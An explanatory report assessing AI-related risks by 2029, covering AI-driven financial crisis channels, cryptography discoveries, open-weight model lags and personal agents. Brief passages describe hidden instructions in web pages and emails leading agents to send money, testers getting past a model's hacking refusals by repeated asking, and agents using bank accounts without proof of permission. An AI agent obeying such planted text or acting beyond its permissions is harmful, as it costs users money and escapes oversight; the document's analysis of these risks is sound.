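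Most jobs will probably change gradually through the end of 2029, because current AI still fails at parts of most jobs and employers have to reorganise the work around those failures. This forecast depends on AI continuing to have such gaps, and four years of low lay-offs are poor evidence that it will. A sharp rise in lay-offs among experienced office workers while the rest of the economy was growing would be a warning that is much harder to explain without AI than weak hiring of young people, which already has several causes.

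## Can AI cause a financial crisis before it changes most jobs?

AI could cause a financial crisis before it changes most jobs, because investors and lenders act on what they expect AI to do, while employers have to wait until it works. An insurer may need years to replace its claims clerks, but an investor who thinks a rival will do so first can sell the insurer's shares in seconds. The most plausible cause of a crisis by the end of 2029 is the debt that finances AI data centres. Borrowers could default on it even if AI never gained another dangerous ability.

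### Why finance reacts first

A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect over many years. Suppose a software firm earns $1 billion a year and investors expect that to continue indefinitely. If they discount future profits at 10% a year, the firm is worth $10 billion. Then a new AI model comes out, and investors decide there is a 20% chance it will wipe out the firm's profits in five years. Five years of profits are worth only $3.8 billion today, so the firm's value drops by 12%, to about $8.8 billion, before it has lost any customers or cut any jobs.

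Borrowing spreads such losses to firms that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a fund invests $10 billion of its own money and $40 billion of borrowed money in shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $5 billion, half its own money. To get back to $4 of loans for every $1 of its own, it has to sell $20 billion of shares and repay loans with the proceeds. It may sell shares in companies that are doing well, which lowers their price for other investors who hold them.

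### Falling shares and failing banks

A fall in share prices makes people poorer on paper. In a financial crisis, banks and other lenders stop lending or payments stop arriving, so even sound businesses can't pay their staff.

A large fall in share prices needn't cause a financial crisis. Companies on the Nasdaq, the US stock exchange that lists many technology firms, lost about $5 trillion in value between 2000 and 2002, but the American recession was mild. Risky "subprime" mortgages came to only about $1.3 trillion in 2007. Losses on part of them still helped start the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, because banks had bought so much of the debt with borrowed money. The damage therefore depends heavily on who bears the loss. A $10 billion fall in share prices isn't serious harm by itself, but almost any banking crisis would be.

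The fall in AI stocks in November 2026 was a test. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week to 20 November, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Nasdaq index rose by 6.7% over the following week, based on closing prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) and Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, recovered at most about half of its fall from its recent peak.

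The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that week, found that existing weaknesses had amplified some recent price swings but that little of the trouble had spread between markets. Investors had lost about as much in five days as in the whole dot-com crash, but banks kept lending.

### Borrowed money and disappointing revenue

When an AI company signs a long contract for computing power, a developer uses the contract to borrow money for a data centre and its chips. If the AI company's sales disappoint, it may cut its orders or ask for easier terms, and the developer may be unable to repay its lenders. Those lenders then become more cautious with all their customers.

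The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had already counted more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to a Chinese summary of its November report, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). This debt made up about 31% of the bonds issued by financially strong companies outside the finance industry. The Bank of England's figure, as Dow Jones reports it, is only 8%, but it counts only the AI-related bonds of the hyperscalers, the technology giants that run the largest data centres, and compares them with a wider group of bonds.

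Bonds are only part of what companies have promised to pay. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said AI companies have more than $3 trillion in obligations outside their balance sheets, such as future leases and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He warned that complex deals make it harder to tell who would bear the losses.

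Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Quarterly revenue had been only $1.4 billion a year earlier, so it may well grow enough to cover the commitments, but Anthropic can't afford a long pause in growth.

Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge.

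The Federal Reserve thinks these arrangements could let large companies absorb the losses of smaller ones and so protect the wider financial system, according to *聯儲局調查*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. But it also thinks the large companies may be exposed to much bigger losses than their balance sheets show. Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of the chips their customers use as security for loans. They would have to pay out on these guarantees when demand for chips was low, which is also when their own sales would be falling.

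Three of the worst days for AI shares in late 2026 followed bad news about AI as a business. The sources are Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) and two Xinhua reports, one on 20 November and the other titled *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What worried investors | Nasdaq index | Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker |
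|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | The expansion of AI data centres | −5.5% | −9.3% |
| 20 November | Reports that regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting | −5.3% | −14.0% |
| 4 December | Weak revenue at OpenAI, and reports that Nvidia would file its accounts late | −2.4% | −7.8% |

An AI model can do very well in a security test and still disappoint the people who lent money for its data centres. At the end of November, OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Customers' response to its new model, GPT-6.2, had been muted, even though a version of the model had just solved Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hacking test.

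Technical progress can hurt the same investors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which cut the company's value by almost $600 billion. The shares reached a new record that summer, but the ECB still lists competition from cheaper models among the things that could disrupt share prices, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

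AI profits could also arrive too late, a risk that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Because loans fall due on fixed dates, a developer that has to repay in 2028 could go bankrupt even if AI eventually earns everything its supporters expect.

If lenders lost a fifth of the $1.1 trillion in public debt that the Federal Reserve links to advanced computing, the loss would be $220 billion, or 22 times the threshold for serious harm. Much of this would be a real loss, because the builders would have used labour, equipment and land on data centres that few people needed. The Federal Reserve compares the AI boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The cables laid then stayed useful for decades, but AI chips usually go out of date in a few years,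 so lenders who seize a data centre may not recover much.

### Firms that a new model might replace

AI's success can also hurt lenders. In early February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do legal and other office work, investors sold shares in software and professional information companies. These companies lost about $285 billion in market value in one day, when hardly any of their customers could have switched to AI tools yet.

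A firm whose shares have collapsed finds it harder to borrow, and may have to repay old loans just as customers start to leave. If this happens to many similar firms at once, their lenders suffer too. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money to companies without going through a bank, are among the most exposed because they have lent heavily to software firms. The Federal Reserve reports that investors have been taking more money out of some of these funds than they put in, and that the funds have limited withdrawals. AI is probably only one of several reasons investors are taking money out.

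The ECB warned in May that private credit also funds part of the American AI boom, and that European finance could be at risk if it became more exposed to such lenders (Ara, 2026). A fund that has lent to both software firms and data centres could lose money on the software loans if AI does very well, or on the data centre loans if it does badly. Losses from software loans alone seem less likely to cause a crisis, because a firm that loses customers over several years gives its lenders time to prepare. A sudden loss of confidence in the funds would be harder to manage.

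### Many traders, one model

Suppose a hundred funds use AI models trained on much the same data. When bad news arrives, the models recommend selling the same shares at once, and there are too few buyers. Prices fall, forcing funds that have borrowed to sell more. Somebody could also set this off deliberately by planting a false report that all the models read. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr described both dangers in November, but said traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade on its own.

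The evidence therefore comes from simpler software. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones, an index of large American companies, down by about 9% at its lowest point. The index recovered most of the sudden drop within half an hour. A crash that short does little lasting harm unless someone misses a payment in the meantime.

Lenders that share an AI model can all make the same mistake, which emerges slowly and is hard to undo. Suppose 50 banks each lend $2 billion using the same AI, which predicts that they will lose 2% of the money, but the true figure is 5%. They all discover the error in the same recession, and together they lose $3 billion more than they planned for. If each bank had used its own model, some would have overestimated their losses and others underestimated them, so the errors would have partly cancelled out. Before 2008, the main credit-rating agencies'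 models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole United States, and investors around the world relied on their ratings. This is the best evidence that shared models can contribute to a crisis, though it involved no modern AI.

Agents could also make bank runs faster. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly online and without AI agents. An agent monitoring for signs of trouble could move its owner's money within seconds. Deposit insurance reduces this risk, since ordinary customers have little reason to withdraw savings that the government guarantees. But agents might still move insured money for a slightly better interest rate. Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to use customers' accounts without proof of permission.

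### Attacks on banks and payment systems

A cyberattack could cause a financial crisis even if nobody had made a bad investment. Suppose a bank owes $3 billion to other banks by noon, but hackers have shut down its systems. The other banks had planned to use that money for their own payments. They don't know whether the first bank can pay at all, so they hold on to their cash, and by evening even companies with plenty of money can't pay their suppliers.

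The hacking skills of recent models have made the first step easier, and the Bank of England warns that open-weight models make those skills available to more criminals. Financial firms also rely on a few technology suppliers, so one successful attack on a supplier could affect hundreds of firms.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, including those of banks and airlines. One estimate put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, about half the threshold for serious harm, even though a repair was available within hours. An attacker who crashed computers and also corrupted the records of who owes what could keep banks shut for much longer.

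Nobody has yet used AI to help shut down a major payment system, and large banks are better defended than most organisations. Still, about 43% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed named cyberattacks as a risk, and respondents judged that cyberattacks and government debt could have the most severe consequences.

### Can banks absorb the shock?

In the same survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, compared with 50% in the spring, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). These figures show how many people are worried, but give little indication of how likely they think a crisis is.

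Supervisors have good reasons for some confidence that even a severe fall in AI shares would not cause another crisis like 2008, mainly because banks are much stronger than they were in 2007. A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and American banks report capital levels near record highs. The ECB says that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets and are in a strong position to absorb shocks. The Bank of England has kept a special 2% buffer, which it can release in bad times so that banks keep lending, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

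The argument is weaker for lenders that aren't banks. Safeguards for them are less developed, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Hedge funds in the United States are borrowing more than at any time since records began in 2013, and banks lend to many of these funds, so losses could reach banks indirectly. Governments also have less money for a rescue, because their debts and interest costs have risen. The Bank of England thinks trouble in AI, energy and government debt is increasingly likely to come at the same time.

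A bank with twice the required capital still can't make payments while its computers are down, so protection against cyberattacks depends on backups and on practice in working without the usual systems.

Even if every bank survives, the end of the boom could cause a recession. AI investment has been an important source of American economic growth in 2026, and the Federal Reserve warns that unexpectedly weak profits could lead to lower share prices, tighter credit and less investment. Construction workers and engineers would probably be among the first to lose their jobs. Because the cause would be that AI investments had earned too little, training these workers to do work AI can't do wouldn't help much until companies started investing again.

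## Which advances are unlikely to do serious harm soon?

AI advances in weather forecasting, drug discovery, routine prescribing and most of mathematics are unlikely to do serious harm by the end of 2029, although AI has become much better at all of them. For each advance, either nobody can describe how it would cause $10 billion of damage, or causing that damage would require a step that takes years. Mathematics is the hardest to judge, because the encryption that protects banks and governments depends on certain problems being too hard to solve, and in 2026 AI started finding faster ways to solve some of them.

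### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people about a day longer to prepare. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the official US forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead.

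Better AI weather forecasts are unlikely to help anyone do much damage, because predicting a storm doesn't change its course and the official forecasts are already public. Mistakes are more worrying, because one bad forecast could leave a whole city unprepared, and a major hurricane can easily do more than $10 billion of damage. But most of that damage would happen even with a perfect forecast, because buildings can't be moved. Human forecasters also still make the official forecast. The risk could become serious if weather services stopped running the older, physics-based models to save money, and then faced a storm unlike any in the AI's training data.

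### New drugs and acne creams

On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). Few people outside the trial will therefore take the drug before late 2029 to late 2030. AI may have shortened the search for the molecule, but doctors still have to wait to see how the drug affects patients' lungs.

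Clinical trials can miss serious side effects. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and went on sale in 1999. Researchers later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004. A drug found with AI could also cause harm that trials miss, but there is no good reason to think this is more likely than with any other new drug. The risk would grow if regulators began to accept computer predictions in place of some trials.

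AI prescribing affects patients much sooner. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

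Some of the prescriptions will probably be wrong. Suppose the AI eventually treats 1 million people a year and gives 2% of them the wrong cream, and each mistake costs $500 in further treatment and lost work. That would harm 20,000 people and cost $10 million a year, a thousandth of the threshold for serious harm. Those people still deserve protection, and medical regulators and courts routinely handle cases like theirs, but harm on this scale doesn't call for the kind of precautions that people take against a pandemic.

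This judgment might not hold for other medicines. A system that prescribed opioids to anyone who described the right symptoms would attract people willing to lie, and they would quickly share the stories that worked. A weekly sample would also be a weak check on a national service, because a faulty update could affect thousands of patients before the next review.

### Proofs that software is safe

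Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many programs reuse. A simple program can verify every logical step of a machine-checkable proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Such proofs used to take years. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

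AI that can prove an attack won't work helps defenders far more than attackers, who can do little with such a proof. Attackers could still learn from failed proofs, because an attempt may fail exactly where the program has a flaw. Claude, for example, had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could finish its proofs. But other AI tools already find flaws quickly, so failed proofs probably add little to the danger.

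False confidence is a bigger concern. A proof covers only the property that somebody chose to prove. For example, one of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't rule out memory errors on larger inputs or protect against stolen passwords. The advance could do harm if companies took "proved" to mean "safe" and neglected their other defences.

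### Theorems and algorithms

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

Most of this work gives an attacker nothing to use. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, doesn't help anyone break RSA, a common form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of working out which two large primes were multiplied together. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and a codebreaker could have written software that assumed it was true, which would have worked just as well before the proof. To break a code, an attacker needs an algorithm that a computer can finish running in a practical amount of time.

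### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis means

Later in October OpenAI published an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any combination of values satisfies every condition.

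With *n* variables there are 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that the number of steps must always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed *c* greater than zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, with an unstated constant multiplying the exponent. For any such *c*, that number eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn), so the hypothesis is false.

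"Eventually" can mean only for enormous puzzles. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new exponent for a puzzle with 65,536 variables is exactly 65,536, which is no better than trying every combination. Halving the exponent would take a puzzle with 2^256 variables, or about 10^77, which is within a factor of roughly a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles.

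Encryption also relies on other problems. Mathematicians have known for decades how to find the prime factors of large numbers in less than exponential time, and engineers responded by making RSA keys longer. The refutation therefore doesn't break any encryption by itself. But it does remove a reason to believe that many other problems are hard, because researchers had based their arguments for this on the hypothesis.

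A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would be far more serious, since it could break most of the encryption on the internet. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He may well be right, but he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding new proofs within five years.

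### What AI has found in cryptography

AI has also attacked codes directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher not expert in this branch of cryptography.

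The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, one computer would need less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that its designers withdrew it. Wetmore, who works for a security company, calls the episode good news for the review process. That seems fair, because it is much better to find a flaw before anyone depends on the scheme.

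The same model made an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has only 7 of the real cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible in practice.

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards that are replacing older encryption. Like the 3-SAT algorithm, the attack is currently harmless in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that it would need a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the smallest keys.

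Much more serious news followed two days later, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". On 5 December Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the companies also denied any immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the affected codes and are keeping their methods secret.

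Outsiders therefore had to guess where the weakness was. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says the programmer Filippo Valsorda studied the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance and suspected a new attack on common elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which can be used instead of RSA, lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already recommended the same alternatives. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, says The New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness was indeed in elliptic-curve cryptography.

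Even if the report is right, the attack may not be practical. The best published attack on the most common curves takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call a curve broken if somebody reduced that to 2^100. But a billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would still need about 40,000 years to finish. Nobody has published an estimate of how many steps an attack using the new weakness would take.

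### Is AI codebreaking a hazard?

AI codebreaking is not one of the harmless advances. A foreign intelligence service only has to record encrypted messages, find or steal a way to break the encryption, and read them. The main obstacle was the difficulty of the mathematics, which AI has started to reduce. The damage could easily exceed $10 billion, because the same few codes protect bank accounts, software updates and state secrets.

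The best reason for calm is that the discoveries came at a good time. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that the industry was already moving to new codes, so AI could test them before everyone depended on them. In the elliptic-curve case, American companies and the government also seem to have known about the weakness before criminals did, and a replacement already exists.

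But installing the replacement takes years. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish by 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had planned, which suggests that they expect the attacks to improve. New encryption also can't protect messages that have already been copied. If an adversary records a diplomatic cable in 2026 that has to stay secret until 2040, replacing the encryption in 2027 won't protect it. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

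The discoveries may be expensive even if nobody uses them. Bitcoin had fallen below $41,000 by 5 December, about half its price on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Two days later, the whole cryptocurrency market lost more than $203 billion in 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Crypto Bloodbath Sees $203B Wiped Out in 24 Hours* (2026). A fall in cryptocurrency prices, like a fall in share prices, isn't serious harm by itself.

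A rushed upgrade could do more lasting damage. Soghoian warns that it would cost more than a planned one and could disable important systems. In 2024 the White House estimated that converting federal systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. Quantum computers had already made most of that spending necessary, so only the extra cost of hurrying is due to AI. That extra cost could still be large across the whole economy.

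*AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the three leading American AI companies have paused their research on breaking encryption at the government's request. The pause may keep new attacks from leaking, but it doesn't remove the models' ability to find them. Anthropic expects other developers to make similar discoveries, and a model that is good at mathematics in general can apply that skill to encryption.

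### How a theorem gains a threat path

The 3-SAT algorithm, a discovery about logic puzzles, has already moved some way towards practical use. Researchers posted simpler versions within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another that appeared about a month after the original. According to a footnote in CIRG's assessment, other researchers had also used the result by 30 November, within five weeks of the discovery, to devise new attacks on structured lattices, which are used to protect real data.

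CIRG says the computation these attacks need grows only "slightly" slower than exponentially, so they are probably useless against keys of normal length. They would become a threat only if somebody enormously reduced that computation while people still relied on the vulnerable codes. CIRG expects researchers to improve Anthropic's separate lattice attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break any real system.

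The danger of a new mathematical result depends mostly on whether it provides an algorithm, whether that algorithm is fast at the sizes people use, and whether people rely on the difficulty of the problem it solves to protect anything. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't provide a way to break a code, and the 3-SAT algorithm is too slow. The elliptic-curve weakness, if the newspaper is right, affects codes used all over the world. Outsiders don't know how fast the attack is or how much faster it could become.

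### What the harmless cases have in common

The safest advances tend to do one narrow job that isn't a step towards serious harm. DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, can't write a phishing email. Being narrow doesn't make a tool safe on its own, because the biology tools that RAND rated "red" for potential misuse are narrow too.

A slow physical or legal step also makes harm less likely, because it gives people time to notice problems. Patients can't buy rentosertib until regulators have seen the trial results. However, investors don't wait for such steps, as the fall in software shares in February 2026 showed. A slow step can make an advance more dangerous if it delays defenders, as with the long process of replacing old encryption.

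In most of the low-risk cases, each error affects only a few people. A wrong acne prescription harms one patient, and the next patient may get the right one. But copies of the same software can all fail together, as they did after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. AI prescribing, as in the Utah pilot, could therefore harm many patients at once if a single system wrote prescriptions for the whole country.

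These advances also mainly benefit defenders or the public, with machine-checked proofs the clearest example. But an advance that favours defenders is only safe if they can act on it before attackers do. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, they found software flaws much faster than they could repair them.

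## How fast can a harmless advance become a hazardous one?

An AI ability that is harmless today can become hazardous in about six months if somebody publishes a free copy of it, or in an afternoon if somebody connects the model to a bank account. Neither change requires the model to improve. People who expect most advances to stay harmless "for some years" are therefore assuming that three things won't change much, though all three changed considerably in 2026: who can use an ability, what AI systems have permission to do, and how fast AI improves.

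### How far behind are open-weight models?

Defenders can prepare in the months between the release of a closed model and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight one. Once the open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it or enforce safeguards on it.

Researchers estimate this lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then comparing the release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated company networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

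Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking slightly higher, at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see.

| Source | Ability compared | Lag of open-weight models |
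|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests may measure general ability better, because public questions circulate online and developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Open-weight developers may gain more from this than closed ones.

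A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which had just improved very quickly. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If open models had kept to the usual lag, one as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November, but neither estimate for hacking shows that one did.

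Open models can already do some of the work that made Mythos Preview alarming. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. This was easier than finding new flaws, but even people who install every update the day it arrives would have been exposed.

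### Copying and falling prices

One way to catch up with a stronger model is distillation, or training a model on the stronger one's outputs. A developer might send the stronger model a million questions, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer paid for.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. In November Reuters cited one unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. American companies could lengthen China's lag by detecting and blocking customers who collect answers in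 bulk, but this would gain less time if distillation is only one of several factors.

Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, it made the model harder to copy as well as harder to misuse. A company that sells a model to millions of people has much less control over the model's outputs.

A high price can protect people for a while after a new ability appears. An ability that costs $10,000 per attempt is of little use to most petty criminals. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much recent progress on advanced tests has depended on more expensive models.

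But this protection can disappear within months. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. A criminal with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks with the first model and more than 3,500 with the second. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused to help with hacking, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

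In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year. An attacker then no longer needs to rent computing power from a company that might notice what they are doing.

### Twelve months of repairs

Suppose a new closed model finds a flaw in 12,000 hospital systems, and technicians can repair 1,000 a month. Repairing them all will take 12 months. If an equally capable open-weight model is released after six months, 6,000 systems will still have the flaw, and the last of them will be exposed for six more months to anyone who downloads the model.

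The number of exposed systems matters as well as the length of that period. In this example, 6,000 systems are still unrepaired when the open model arrives. They stay exposed for another three months on average, for a total of 18,000 system-months.

| Lag before the open model arrives | Repairs per month | Systems still unrepaired | Time until the last repair | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
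| 6 months | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6 months | 18,000 system-months |
| 4 months | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 months | 32,000 system-months |
| 9 months | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months | 4,500 system-months |
| 6 months | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2 months | 3,000 system-months |

Lengthening the lag from six months to nine cuts total exposure by three-quarters. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most. A few months can be very valuable if technicians spend them repairing systems, and almost worthless otherwise. But the last row supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because repairing systems 50% faster helps even more than three extra months of delay and doesn't require keeping useful models from anyone.

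The example optimistically assumes that repairs start on the first day. If the hospitals hear about the flaw three months late, they lose half of their six-month head start. Some attackers also won't wait for an open model, because they can steal access to a closed one or find a way round its safeguards.

Safeguards in biology have the same limited lifetime. Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 doesn't stop anyone from using an open-weight model with the same knowledge of biology. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is based only on hacking tests, and AISI warns against applying it to other fields, so open-weight models may take a different amount of time to catch up in biology. If near-universal screening of DNA orders takes three years to establish, even a lag of ten months would leave more than two years in which these models are available but the screening is not yet in place.

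### When an AI system gets an account of its own

An AI system can do serious harm on its own only if it has the ability, the inclination and the access. Ability means it could carry out the harmful act. Inclination means it would try to, whether because of its training, a mistake or someone's instructions. Access means it can reach what it would damage, such as a database, a bank account or another company's network.

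A model needs ability, willingness and access to cause harm. One that is able and willing to empty a savings account can't do so without access to it. One that has the password but always asks the owner before moving money is also fairly safe, as long as the owner reads each request. Because one missing element is enough to prevent the harm, the other two can grow for years without anybody noticing.

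For most of their history, chatbots had no access to their users' accounts, so a chatbot could write a bad email but a person had to send it. In 2026 companies began selling personal agents that act through those accounts. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. Fortune reported in December that they had become available to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for a rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

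Ordinary mistakes by such agents are unlikely to add up to serious harm. Suppose 10 million agents each do ten tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 results in a $500 mistake. The agents would make 1,000 such mistakes a day, costing about $180 million a year, or less than 2% of the threshold.

The danger is much greater if many agents make the same mistake at once. Agents read web pages and emails written by strangers, some of which may contain hidden instructions, such as an order to send money. If one hidden instruction worked on all 10 million agents and each had access to $1,000, the loss could reach $10 billion. An instruction is very unlikely to work on every agent, and banks would stop many of the payments. A spending limit of $50 per agent would reduce the maximum loss to $500 million. The limit would be cheap to impose, but companies and users would have to accept the inconvenience.

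### Why Anthropic raised a risk level

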